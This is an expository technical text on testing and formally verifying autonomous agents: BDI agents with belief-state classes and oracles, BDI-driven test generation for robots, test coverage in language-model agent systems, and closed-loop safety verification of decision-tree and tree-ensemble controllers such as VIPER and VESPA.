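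| Applicable plans | Belief states | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| train, bicycle, bus | train imminent, dry, has a bicycle | 1 |
| train, bus | train imminent, and either raining or no bicycle (or both) | 3 |
| bicycle, bus | no train imminent, dry, has a bicycle | 1 |
| bus | no train imminent, and either raining or no bicycle (or both) | 3 |

With 4 classes instead of 8 states, there are at most 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 histories to test. The actual number is lower because failed plans no longer count. For example, once the train plan has failed, whether another train is due doesn't affect the next choice, so the four classes reduce to two.

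The grouping is safe only if beliefs do nothing except determine which plans are applicable. If a step in the bus plan used the belief about rain, perhaps to choose a stop with a shelter, a test in dry weather would not cover the plan in the rain. The grouping also fails if the platform uses beliefs to choose among the applicable plans, for example by preferring the train in wet weather.

Belief states in the same class can also lead to different classes later. Suppose no train is due and it is raining. Only the bus plan is applicable, whether or not the agent has a bicycle. If the bus plan fails and the rain stops, an agent with a bicycle can cycle home, while an agent without one has no plan left. A tester who uses the classes to choose which histories to test therefore still has to script the beliefs themselves.

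Yes-or-no beliefs are less artificial than they may look. Fisher and colleagues point out that the decision-making agent in a layered system rarely bases a choice on a sensor's exact value. The control software below the agent monitors the sensor and alerts the agent when the value reaches a threshold, so the agent receives a yes or a no.

The number of cases grows quickly as beliefs become more detailed. Winikoff and Cranefield explain that when a plan's context condition contains a variable, the plan has a separate applicable instance for each value that satisfies the condition. If the train plan required "a train to some station near home", a timetable with five suitable trains would give the agent five versions of the plan. In languages such as Jason, where a context condition can draw on logical rules as well as stored facts, the number of instances can be infinite, in which case a tester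 could only sample them.

A tester can write the beliefs that a test needs directly into the agent's store of beliefs. This is quick and exact, but it bypasses the agent's sensing and can produce combinations of beliefs that the agent would never acquire in use. Alternatively, the tester can arrange events so that the agent acquires the beliefs by itself. This is more realistic, but the events must fit the agent's timing. For the agent to cycle home after the bus strike, the rain must stop before the agent looks for another plan. If it stops a moment later, the agent finds no applicable plan and the goal fails, even though the same events happened in the same order.

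### Judging the result

The tester must then decide whether the agent behaved correctly, and cannot reliably judge this by whether it achieved its goal. In the traffic examples from Winikoff and Cranefield, turning every light green was wrong even though it achieved the goal, and an agent that failed to route cars past the closed bridge had behaved correctly.

The two traffic cases need different oracles. To catch the green lights, the oracle needs a rule missing from the agent's goal, that conflicting streams of traffic must never have a green light at the same time. Anyone who can see the lights can check this. To approve the failure at the bridge, the oracle must establish that no other reasonable route existed, which requires an up-to-date road map, possibly a better one than the agent had, and a separate solution to the routing problem. Failures are therefore often harder to judge than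 successes, and a BDI agent with failure handling can fail in a very large number of ways.

False beliefs add another problem. Fisher and colleagues describe a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. It should conclude that it can leave an area only if it believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. If its sensors miss a person buried under rubble, it can wrongly believe the area is empty and leave that person behind. They do not consider this decision incorrect, because it was the best one the robot could make with the information it had.

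An end-to-end test runs the whole robot and checks only the outcome. If the robot leaves an area without reporting a survivor, there are four possibilities.

| Is there a survivor? | What the robot believes as it leaves | Outcome | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | the area is empty | survivor left behind | sensing |
| yes | the search is unfinished | survivor left behind | reasoning |
| no | the area is empty | nobody left behind | none |
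| no | the search is unfinished | nobody left behind | reasoning |

If the robot leaves a survivor behind, the test fails, but the result does not show whether the sensors missed the person or the robot stopped searching too early. An engineer might therefore fit better sensors when the fault is in the plan. A robot that stops searching too early can also pass the test if the area is empty, so a tester who mostly uses empty areas may never notice the fault.

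The tester can separate these cases with a record of the robot's beliefs at each choice. Comparing the beliefs with the world reveals sensing faults, and comparing the choice with the beliefs reveals reasoning faults. BDI agents suit this method because their beliefs, goals and plans are explicit. Fisher and colleagues contrast them with systems controlled by neural networks, whose reasons for acting are often opaque.

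Fisher and colleagues distinguish an agent that knowingly chooses a dangerous option from one that does so unknowingly, and this is the main reason they want to know why an agent acted. They consider it most important to show that an agent never chooses an option it believes is unsafe. They use model checking to show this, but a tester can apply the same distinction to recorded runs.

They give two arguments for judging choices rather than outcomes. The first is that nobody has a perfect model of the real world, so nobody can be certain what an action will do. The second is that people already judge each other this way. Someone who competently makes the safest decision they can, using all the information they have, has behaved safely even if the result is bad. Aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe, and rarely examines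 the pilot's decisions any further. Engineers can examine an agent's choices instead of assuming they are good.

This standard is weak because an ignorant agent can easily meet it. A rescue robot with broken sensors might believe that every area was empty and leave every survivor behind without making a faulty decision. Fisher and colleagues allow for this by treating the accuracy and reliability of the agent's beliefs as a separate question. Their work covers only the agent's choices, so someone still has to test the sensing, and a user of the robot needs both results.

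### When old results stop being valid

Adding a plan to a BDI agent requires no change to its existing plans, but it can change what the agent does in situations already tested. Suppose a programmer gives the go-home agent a taxi plan whose context condition is that it is raining. Only 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of the 512 belief histories are dry at all three choices. In the other 448, or seven out of eight, the taxi plan is applicable at least once, so the agent may do something it never did in the earlier tests.

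The new plan also increases the number of belief-state classes from 4 to 6, because rainy states differ from dry states without a bicycle. The agent can also choose up to four times, so the maximum number of grouped histories rises from 64 to 6⁴ = 1,296.

The number of old test results that no longer hold depends on how the platform selects plans. If it always takes the first applicable plan in the order the programmer wrote them, and the taxi plan comes last, the agent will call a taxi only after the bus plan has failed, so most of the earlier results will still hold. If the platform can select any applicable plan, a test in the rain that once ended at the bus stop may end in a taxi.

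A change to the rules that produce beliefs can have the same effect. Suppose the agent believes that a train is imminent when the timetable shows one within ten minutes, and a programmer changes this to twenty. An agent with fifteen minutes to wait can now choose the train, even though its plans are unchanged. A test that supplies the timetable will reveal the difference, but one that writes "a train is imminent" directly into the agent's beliefs will give the same result as before, because it skips the rule that changed.

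Adding a plan for an unrelated goal can also change an agent's behaviour. If the agent gains a plan for lending its bicycle to a neighbour, and that plan removes the belief that it has a bicycle, the agent may stop cycling home even though its plans for going home are unchanged. Changing the platform can have similar effects. Winikoff and Cranefield reproduce a passage reporting that Daimler's developers had to do more testing because two tools treated context conditions differently.

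With a record of the agent's beliefs, the tester can also check whether the taxi plan would have been applicable at any choice in an old run, including the final check, when the agent found no plan left. If it would never have been applicable, and the belief rules and the rest of the program are unchanged, the old result still stands. Otherwise the tester must rerun the test and may have to revise the expected result, since taking a taxi in the rain may now be correct.

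### Testing the parts of a BDI agent

Researchers have developed unit tests that check one part of a BDI agent at a time. Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) summarise this work, much of it by Zhang, Thangarajah and Padgham, in *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots*. The tests check an agent's beliefs, for example by trying combinations of values. They also check whether a situation triggers the right plan and whether the agent sends messages at the right time. Padgham, Zhang and colleagues also worked on generating the oracle for such tests automatically from a model, so that the tester would not have to judge each run by hand.

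Unit tests work well for context conditions. The bicycle plan should be applicable in exactly two of the eight belief states, those in which it is dry and the agent has a bicycle. Eight short tests can check this completely. They would catch an error such as writing "raining" instead of "not raining", and the tester could rerun them after every change. They would not show what happens when the agent adopts the bicycle plan after two other plans have failed, since that depends on the events in between.

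The main advantage of a BDI program for debugging is that a developer can trace its behaviour. Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder point out in *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions* (2016) that one can follow a sequence of plans back through the goals and beliefs that activated them. They also checked their own BDI models by running them step by step in Jason. If the go-home agent leaves for the bus stop, a developer can find the plan it was following, then the context condition that made the plan applicable, and then the source of the belief that satisfied that condition. Tracing helps explain a bad run once a test has produced one, but the tester still has to find the belief history that leads to it.

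Automatic test generation is an attempt to find such histories. Winikoff and Cranefield mention a method by Nguyen and colleagues that evolves test cases by keeping and varying those that challenge the agent most. They thought test generation was promising but doubted it would be enough, because an agent may need very many tests and failed plans are difficult to test.

### BDI agents as testers

In 2016 Araiza-Illan and colleagues used BDI agents to generate tests for robot code that was not itself a BDI program. They reasoned that a robot that works with people should be tested with simulated people who behave sensibly. A simulated person who issues random commands will seldom get far enough into a joint task to exercise the interesting parts of the robot's code.

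Their main example is a robot called BERT2 that helps a person assemble a table. The person asks for a table leg, the robot holds one out, and the person tells the robot they are ready. The robot then has a limited time to decide whether to let go. It should release the leg only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand near it and is holding it. The researchers ran the code under test, a state machine with 264 Python statements, in a simulator.

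They generated each test as follows.

1. A controlling BDI agent sends a chosen set of beliefs to other BDI agents, which represent the person and the sensors.
2. These beliefs trigger plans, such as asking for two legs and then getting bored. Another BDI agent, which represents the robot's code, responds.
3. The researchers take the resulting sequence of actions and remove the robot's part. This leaves a script for the person and the sensors.
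4. A second program fills in details such as the angle of the person's head, and the simulator plays the script to the real robot code.

The controlling agent could choose from 38 beliefs: 4 about the number of legs to request, 2 about whether the person got bored, and 32 about the sensor readings for the legs. In principle it could choose any of 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) subsets. The problem of choosing belief states therefore reappeared in the agents that generated the tests.

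In the *Stimulation* paper, Araiza-Illan and colleagues compared three ways to choose the beliefs: by hand, at random within groups, and by reinforcement learning, in which a program learned from rewards it received when its choices made the BDI agents use more of their plans. The program took about three hours to settle on good choices. The baseline tests used random sequences of human commands, without BDI agents. All three BDI methods produced tests that reached the highest code coverage in the experiment, while the baseline tests generally had low coverage.

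The results are more mixed for two of the robot's requirements. The robot must release the leg when all three sensors show that the person is ready, and it must not close its hand when the person's hand is too near.

| Source of the tests | Number of tests | Tests that checked the release requirement | Tests that caught the hand closing too near a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDI, beliefs chosen by hand | 138 | 91 | 12 |
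| BDI, beliefs chosen at random | 100 | 7 | 10 |
| BDI, beliefs chosen by learning | 134 | 24 | 11 |
| Random commands | 100 | 1 | 20 |

The release requirement applies only when the handover has gone well up to that point. Hand-picked beliefs reached that situation far more often than the other methods and produced the only violation of the requirement, in which the robot was too slow to let go. Learning did better than random choice but much worse than hand-picking. The random commands caught the unsafe hand movement twice as often as any BDI method. The paper concludes that the learning approach "clearly outperforms existing approaches" in coverage, diversity and automation. The table supports the claim about automation, but it also shows that a method with low coverage can be good at exposing a particular fault.

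The baseline also matters in the other BERT2 experiment, reported in the *Control Code* paper. Araiza-Illan and colleagues again used 138 BDI tests and compared them with 30 random tests in which the person never asked for a leg. The random tests could not check three of the four requirements, so their failure to find violations of those three is not evidence in favour of BDI agents.

*Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) has the fullest comparison. It added a second robot, which brings food to a person with limited mobility, clears the table and checks the fridge and taps while a small dog wanders about. It also added a stronger method to compare with the BDI agents, model checking. The researchers modelled the robot, the person and the sensors as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and expressed situations of interest as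 logical properties. A model checker then searched the automata for a run that reached each situation, and these runs became tests of the real code.

Each method supplied 160 tests for the table task and 50 for the home-care task. The BDI tests together covered 92% of the robot's code in the table task and 86% in the home-care task, the highest figures of the three methods. These figures are the percentage of lines that ran, which is a weaker measure than full branch coverage and does not show how many sequences of events the tests explored.

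They also grouped the combinations of human and robot behaviour in the table task into 14 kinds, such as the person asking for four legs and the robot finding the person ready at least once. Both the BDI agents and the timed automata reached all 14. The random tests missed three, including the example above.

The next table gives the number of tests in which each method exposed a violation. It omits two requirements of the table task that the robot never violated.

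| Requirement | Random | Timed automata | BDI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table: decide about the leg in time | 4 | 50 | 16 |
| Table: release the leg if the person is ready | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Table: keep hold of the leg if the person is not ready | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Table: do not close the hand near the person | 31 | 2 | 4 |
| Home: bring food from the fridge to the table | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Home: wait at the charging station when idle | 7 | 16 | 7 |
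| Home: keep below the speed limit | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Home: do not stand still for long elsewhere | 36 | 46 | 38 |

Araiza-Illan and colleagues call the BDI tests the most effective at finding violations, because only they exposed a violation of the rule about keeping hold of the leg. In the table task, the BDI tests exposed violations of four requirements, the timed automata three and the random tests two. But only two tests out of 160 exposed the leg violation, which could be luck. The timed automata exposed violations more often for six of the eight requirements in the results table. Repeated violations may all come from one fault, as when the home-care robot hits the dog, falls over and cannot finish its task, so we can't tell from these counts which method finds the most faults.

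The evidence that BDI agents saved effort is clearer. For the table task, the BDI model took about 6 hours to build and the timed automata took about 10.5. For the home-care task, they took 3 hours and 5.5 hours. The researchers also found choosing beliefs easier than writing logical properties. Both examples are small, and the researchers say the method needs trials on richer cases and industrial-scale code.

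Changing beliefs directly is also limited because the researchers generated every test before the simulation began, so the simulated person followed a fixed script and could not respond to anything unexpected the robot did. They consider this suitable when the models of the system and its environment stay the same, but say that robots that learn and adapt will need tests generated during the run. The experiments show that beliefs are a convenient way to steer a simulated person, but they did not test a BDI agent's own choices. The method would need to be adapted to do that.

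### Tests of language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents face similar difficulties. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* examines the tests of ten widely used agent systems, focusing on the code whose behaviour depends on the model's output. On average, the developers' tests ran 44% of the lines and 41% of the branches in that code. When the researchers planted small faults in it, the tests detected 34% of them.

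Across the whole programs, tests ran 49% of the lines and 37% of the branches. Branch coverage was slightly better in the code that depended on the model, so the averages for that code don't show that developers neglect it in particular. In a sample of 700 conditions, the tests exercised every outcome of 26%, some outcomes of 25% and no outcomes of 50%.

Tests fully covered half of the conditions that enforced a policy, 38% of those that handled tool calls, and only 18% each of those that handled feedback from earlier actions and those that handled recovery from errors. A tester can often exercise a policy condition by substituting a fixed yes or no for the policy's decision, and the inputs to tools follow a stated format. The study suggests that feedback and recovery conditions are harder to cover because a tester has to reproduce what the agent did beforehand, but it did not test that explanation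 separately.

The planted faults show that judging test results is also a problem. About 38% of the faults were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that tests ran without detecting the change in behaviour. More coverage would help with the first group, while the second requires better oracles or inputs that make the fault visible.

The tests for Kimi Code, a coding agent, did much better than those for the other nine systems. They ran 93% of the lines that depended on the model's output and detected 71% of the planted faults. Kimi Code's developers had built reusable tools that imitate model responses, replay valid sequences of interaction and simulate the agent's environment. The researchers contrast this with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent whose tests also use many imitations but organise them less systematically. OpenClaw's tests ran 57% of the corresponding lines. The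 two projects differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that developers can test context-dependent code much more thoroughly if they build tools that recreate the context.

The researchers then built a test generator, HarnessTester, on the same principle. It looks for code that existing tests miss and guides a language model to write tests that set up the valid history and data needed to reach that code. It found 122 faults in current versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 when the paper appeared. Of 250 past faults in the agents, it detected 43, while the best existing generator detected 2.

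## Why a large decision tree can pass its tests and still fail in use

A decision tree picks its action from the current state alone, so a tester can give it any state directly and see which action it picks. This removes most of the scripting that makes BDI agents laborious to test. But many states lead to each leaf, and in use the tree's actions help determine which states come next.

### Testing one decision

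Exactly one path leads from the root of a decision tree to each leaf. Tests that take every branch reach every leaf and therefore follow every path, so decision trees do not have the gap between branch coverage and path coverage that matters so much for BDI agents. A balanced tree of depth 10, with ten conditions on every path, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves and needs 1,024 tests, which a computer can run almost instantly.

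The delivery robot's tree has five leaves and needs five tests to cover them. But its four conditions have 2⁴ = 16 true-or-false combinations, and eight of those lead to the first leaf, because the robot stops for an obstacle whatever its battery level, load or location. A test with a cardboard box in a corridor covers that leaf, but the robot can still fail at the customer's address. If the customer is standing in the doorway when the robot arrives with the parcel, it detects an obstacle within one metre, stops, and keeps the parcel until the customer walks away.

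The requirements for a robot may omit a situation it meets in use. The decision tree still returns an action, because it returns one for every state, so the omission leaves no gap in the program for a coverage tool to flag.

Leaf coverage can also miss a wrong threshold. Suppose the robot needs 20% of its battery to reach the charger from the far end of the building, but the programmer sets the threshold to 12%. Tests at 5% and 60% cover both outcomes of the condition and pass. In use, the robot keeps delivering at 15% and may run out of power on the way to the charger.

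Testers can guard against this by trying values just either side of each threshold. A balanced tree of depth 10 has 1,023 conditions, so two tests for each adds 2,046 tests, which is still practical. But the tester needs a source other than the tree for where each threshold should be. A tester who copies the thresholds from the tree will try 11% and 12%, see the robot switch from charging to delivering, and wrongly conclude that the threshold is correct. With a learned tree there may be no other source, because the thresholds came from the learning algorithm.

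### Size, repeated conditions and ensembles

A careful reader might spot the 12% in a tree with five leaves, but learned trees can be far larger. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. VIPER's tree for the Atari game Pong achieved a perfect score with 769 nodes, while an older imitation algorithm needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes.

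Some of this size comes from repetition. Suppose an agent should brake if conditions a and b both hold, or if c and d both hold. A tree that starts by testing a has to test c and d in two places, once where a is false and once where a is true but b is false. Each further pair of conditions doubles the number of copies of the tests after it. With ten pairs, a tree that tests them in order has 2,046 inner nodes for only 20 different conditions, and the last pair appears 512 times. An engineer who corrects one of those conditions has to correct every copy. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) call this the replication problem in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, and had to work around it when they encoded rules as trees.

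Tree ensembles are harder still to review. An ensemble consists of several trees, each of which gives every action a score, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Schubert and Höller (2026), in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, give an example with three trees and two actions:

| | Score for action 1 | Score for action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 6 | 1 |
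| Tree 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Tree 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 14 |

The agent takes action 2 even though the first tree strongly favours action 1, so reading a single tree is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

Leaf coverage is also less informative for an ensemble of trees. Each test reaches one leaf in every tree, so 256 well-chosen tests might cover every leaf of 30 trees with 256 leaves each. But the action depends on the combination of leaves, and there are 256³⁰, or about 10⁷², combinations. Many are impossible, for instance because they require a speed both below 3 and above 5, but the tester has to work out which.

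Robustness verification finds how far an input can shift before the output changes, which matters when a sensor reading may be slightly off. For a single tree, this distance is quick to compute by measuring how far the input is from the region of each leaf that gives a different output and taking the smallest result. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

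The problem is NP-complete for tree ensembles, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) credits this result to Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph. According to *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023), the problem remains NP-complete even when each tree contains only one condition, but a restricted class of ensembles can be verified in polynomial time.

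Some large ensembles can still be verified despite the worst-case result. Chen and colleagues treat each leaf as a point in a graph and join two points when some input can reach both leaves. A combination of leaves that a single input can reach is then a group of points all joined to each other. Their algorithm searches for such groups and can stop early with a guaranteed lower bound on robustness. It ran hundreds of times faster than an earlier exact method and gave tight bounds for ensembles of hundreds of deep trees.

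### The same tree in a closed loop

All of this concerns single decisions, but a controller works in a closed loop. For example, suppose a cart's position on a track is a whole number x. At each step, the tree adds 3 to x if x is below 5 and subtracts 2 otherwise. The track ends at 8, so positions of 8 or more are unsafe.

A programmer then changes the condition from "below 5" to "5 or below".

| Position | Next position, condition "below 5" | Next position, condition "5 or below" |
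|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 (unsafe) |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 |

With the original condition, every position from 0 to 7 leads to another position in that range. These eight transitions prove that a cart that starts there never leaves. A set of states that the loop can never leave is called an invariant.

With the altered condition, tests that start at 2 and 7 still cover both branches. Each takes the cart to position 5, as before, and passes. But a run that starts at 1 goes to 4, 7, 5 and then fails by moving to 8. The tests miss this failure because they stop at 5, one step before it.

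Longer tests would easily expose this fault, because a cart that starts at any whole number from 0 to 7 reaches 8 within six steps. The fault is harder to find if the position can be any real number from 0 up to 8. The altered tree then fails only if the cart lands on exactly 5, which happens only from the eight whole-number starting positions. From 1.5, for example, the cart goes to 4.5, 7.5, 5.5, 3.5 and 6.5, then returns to 4.5 and repeats that cycle forever without failing. A tester who picks starting positions at random could run millions of long tests without picking a whole number.

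The number of paths through the loop gives a rough idea of how much there is to test. A tree with L leaves has Lᵀ possible sequences of leaves over T steps. The delivery robot's tree has five leaves, so it has 9,765,625 possible sequences over ten steps and about 9.5 × 10¹³ over twenty. A tree with 1,024 leaves has more than a million over two steps.

Most of these sequences may be impossible. The cart's original tree has two leaves, which gives 1,024 sequences over ten steps. The cart's movement is fully predictable, so only eight of them can occur, one for each starting position. If its wheels sometimes slipped, one starting position could lead to many sequences. The tree would be the same in both cases, so a tester needs a model of the environment to find out which sequences are possible.

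### Three ways to prove a closed loop safe

One way to check a closed loop is to unroll it into a logical formula. The formula contains a separate copy of the state for each step. For the altered tree and T steps it requires that

```
x₀ is between 0 and 7
for each step t from 0 to T−1:
    either xₜ ≤ 5 and xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 3
    or     xₜ > 5 and xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 2
at least one of x₀, …, x_T is 8 or more
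```

A program called a solver then searches for values that satisfy all of these requirements. If it finds some, they describe a failing run. If it proves that none exist, the controller is safe for T steps, but the proof does not cover later steps. For example, if the cart can start only at 0, the solver finds no failure within five steps, but with six it finds the failing run 0, 3, 6, 4, 7, 5, 8.

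Set-based reachability follows a whole set of states at once. For the original tree with real-valued positions, it starts with all positions from 0 up to but not including 8, and splits them at the threshold of 5. Positions below 5 move to the range from 3 up to 8, and the others move to the range from 3 up to 6. Neither range includes 8, and both lie inside the starting range, so there are no new positions to explore. These two calculations prove the tree safe from infinitely many starting positions, for any length of run. For the altered tree, the first range includes 8, so the method catches the fault that random tests would miss.

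Real systems have several state variables, and their sets of reachable states soon take on complicated shapes, so verifiers enclose each set in a simpler shape, such as a box. If a vehicle is always slow near the start of the track and fast far along it, a box around those states also includes being fast near the start, which never happens. A "safe" verdict is still a proof, because the boxes contain every state the system can reach, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm caused by a state it cannot reach.

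The sets of states a verifier tracks also multiply, because a set that crosses a threshold splits into pieces that receive different actions. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that a tree with L leaves can produce up to Lᵀ sets after T steps, one for each possible sequence of leaves.

The remaining approach is to propose an invariant, a set of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe state, and check that one step from any state in the set leads to a state also in the set. If these conditions hold, the controller is safe over runs of any length. Finding a suitable set is the hard part. For a controller that balances a pole, the set of states where the pole is within ten degrees of upright fails the last condition, because a pole at nine degrees may already be falling too fast to save. The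 set must also limit the pole's speed, with a limit that depends on its angle.

Schilling and colleagues prove that, without a limit on the length of the run, the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every tree and environment. This is true even in a very simple environment where the tree's action directly sets how fast each state variable changes, because such a system can simulate any computer program. With a limit on the number of steps, the problem in that environment is PSPACE-complete, among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. The cart shows that particular cases can still be easy.

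### What VIPER proved

VIPER (2018) is the best-known early attempt to verify learned trees in a closed loop. It starts with a neural network that already performs the task well.

1. The network controls the system, and VIPER records the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. VIPER trains a tree on these examples, with more weight on states where a wrong action would be costly.
3. The tree controls the system. It makes mistakes and so reaches states that the network would have avoided.
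4. VIPER asks the network for the right action in those new states, adds them to the examples, trains another tree, and repeats the process.
5. After a set number of rounds it keeps the tree that performs best.

The third step addresses the closed-loop problem, since a tree trained only on the network's runs would have no examples of how to recover from the tree's own errors. This step improves the tree but does not prove anything about it, so the researchers verified the results separately.

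| Task | Nodes in tree | Score | What verification established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 out of 21 | how far the input could shift at five chosen states without changing the action |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 out of 250 | a failing run; after a repair, a proof that the tree never loses |
| Keeping a pole upright on a cart moving right | 3 | 200 out of 200 | the pole stays up for the first ten steps |
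| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 out of 200 | the system settles upright from any state close enough to upright |

Toy Pong is the clearest case of a tree that played perfectly in tests and could still fail. The solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers traced this to a region where the tree took a poor action, and fixed it by adding a condition at the top of the tree. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem, without any change to the tree. With either repair, they proved that the controller never loses. Each verification took less than five seconds.

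That proof combined unrolling with an invariant. The researchers used a formula of fixed length to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies after each return, so the result extends to games of any length.

The other results are more limited. The researchers had no model of how Atari Pong behaves, so they could prove things only about single decisions, not about winning or losing. The proof for the moving cart used a linear approximation of the pole's motion and covered only ten steps of a 200-step task. For the balancing task, the first tree had a perfect score but was not stable, and neither was the network it imitated. The researchers had to train another tree from a different kind of controller to get the stability result.

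### Longer proofs and rarer failures

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) returned to the pole-balancing task with a verifier that can follow a tree for many more steps. They chose six trees with near-perfect scores, three from VIPER and three from SYMPOL, a method that trains trees directly by trial and error. The verifier proved all six safe for ten steps, in line with the earlier result. It could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and for one tree it could prove safety only up to step 27.

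Two of the six trees are known to fail, because the researchers found runs in which they break the safety rule before step 200. One of them failed from only 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starting states. At that rate, a thousand test runs would have about one chance in 8,000 of revealing the fault, and a tester would need roughly 25 million runs for a 95% chance. For the other four, the missing proof does not show that a failure exists, because the verifier may have raised a false alarm or run out of memory.

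A high score in this task was not a good sign of safety, even though the controller earns reward for every step until it breaks the safety rule. König and colleagues explain that the score is an average over many starts, so a few bad runs among thousands of good ones barely lower it.

They then used the verifier's results to improve the trees. When the verifier finds a set of states that breaks the rule, their method traces back to the earlier states that led to the failure. It then retrains the tree, starting half of the practice runs from those earlier states, and verifies the new tree. For comparison, they also retrained the same trees using only ordinary starting states.

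| Task | Requirement | Before retraining | Retrained from ordinary starts | Retrained from failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | stay within limits for 200 steps | 63.8 steps proved, on average | at least 85.2 steps | at least 92.7 steps |
| Drive a car out of a valley | reach the goal within 200 steps from every start | 0 of 60 runs proved | 46 of 60 | 53 of 60 |

The valley results are strong because the proof covers every starting position. False alarms also appear to have been rare in this task, since 98.6% of the groups of starting states without a proof contained a real failing run. Retraining on failures helped, but ordinary retraining followed by verification achieved much of the same gain.

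The pole results show how quickly the computation needed for a proof grows. No tree reached 200 proved steps, and the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs. Retraining also lowered the trees' mean score from 496 to 423 out of 500. König and colleagues think this is because the practice runs ended at step 200, while the score counts 500 steps. Retraining can therefore make a tree safer during the steps the proof covers but worse afterward.

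VIPER and VESPA check the state only at regular intervals, so they would miss a flying vehicle that leaves its safety corridor just after one check and returns before the next. Schilling and colleagues built the first verifier that follows a tree-controlled system continuously between decisions. They used it to prove that a simulated four-rotor aircraft controlled by a 177-node tree stays in its corridor and reaches the goal. For a five-node tree that balances a pole, the verifier eventually found no new states, which proved that the tree keeps the pole balanced forever.

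Their experience suggests that the number of nodes is a poor guide to how hard a tree is to verify. Several leaves may give the same action, and a run may never reach others. Repeatedly splitting sets of reachable states that straddled a threshold slowed the verifier most. A preliminary attempt to verify a controller that swings the pole up from a hanging position failed.

### Proofs for ensembles

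Jain and colleagues extended closed-loop verification to tree ensembles through predicate abstraction. The verifier takes a list of statements, such as "the truck is full", and groups together the states in which the same statements are true. It then checks whether the controller can move from one group to another. If no chain of groups leads to an unsafe state, the controller is safe. If a chain does, the verifier checks whether any real run follows it. If no real run does, the verifier adds statements that divide the groups more finely and tries again.

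Earlier researchers had asked whether a small robot would ever choose to drive into a wall directly in front of it, which involves checking a single decision. In one of their test problems, Jain and colleagues asked whether it would ever drive into a wall several steps away, so the verifier had to follow the control loop through a series of decisions.

Schubert and Höller recently compared predicate abstraction with symbolic search, which stores huge sets of states in a compact diagram and computes the next states for all of them at once. They used 30 ensembles for problems such as stacking blocks and moving freight, and limited each attempt to 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. Predicate abstraction determined whether the ensemble was safe in 26 cases. The best version of symbolic search did so in 27, often much faster, and the different versions together did so in 29. Twenty-eight of these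 are safe and one is unsafe. The remaining ensemble has 20 trees of depth up to 8. Nobody knows whether it is safe, but symbolic search ruled out any failure within 28 steps.

These results are more encouraging than those for the pole. Verification usually succeeded even though the ensembles are large, with up to 30 trees and depths of up to 15. But the state variables in these problems are whole numbers within fixed limits, so the number of states is finite. The pole's angle and speed vary continuously, and small errors in the boxes build up from one step to the next.

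### Whether trees are easier to verify than neural networks

Engineers often choose decision trees because they are easier to verify than neural networks. In the VIPER experiments, computing how far an input could shift before the action changed took under 2.9 seconds for each of five states with the 769-node Pong tree. A leading tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of those states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Jain and colleagues found that tree ensembles were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify than the neural networks they had learned from, and performed about as well.

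Part of the reason is that each condition in these trees compares one variable with a fixed number, so every leaf corresponds to a box of states, and a verifier can split a box at a threshold without error. A neural network divides the states along far more complicated boundaries.

Trees also have the disadvantage that they can respond to two almost identical states with opposite actions, as the cart's tree does on either side of 5. Schilling and colleagues point out that a neural network with continuous outputs usually responds to similar states with similar actions, which helps to keep a set of states together. In their quadrotor comparison, the tree was still faster to verify. An earlier team had to split the starting states into 16 parts to verify a neural network for the same task, and each part took between 10 and 59 minutes. The tree needed no split and took 84 seconds or 6.5 minutes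 (the paper gives both figures). However, the tree only imitated the network, so the proofs are about two different controllers.

In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) avoid that problem by converting a network into a tree that always chooses the same action as the network. Their method works because each unit in the networks they studied either passes on a positive number or outputs zero. Once the units that output zero are known, the rest of the network is simple arithmetic. The tree checks, unit by unit, whether the number is positive, and skips any check whose result already follows from earlier ones. It then compares the scores of the possible actions.

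An engineer can verify the tree and run the network, because the proof applies to both. Verification was up to 21 times faster for a task in which a car climbs out of a valley, but only about twice as fast for pole balancing. The tree is easier for a verifier to handle, but it may not be easier for a person to read, because each condition can involve all of the inputs.

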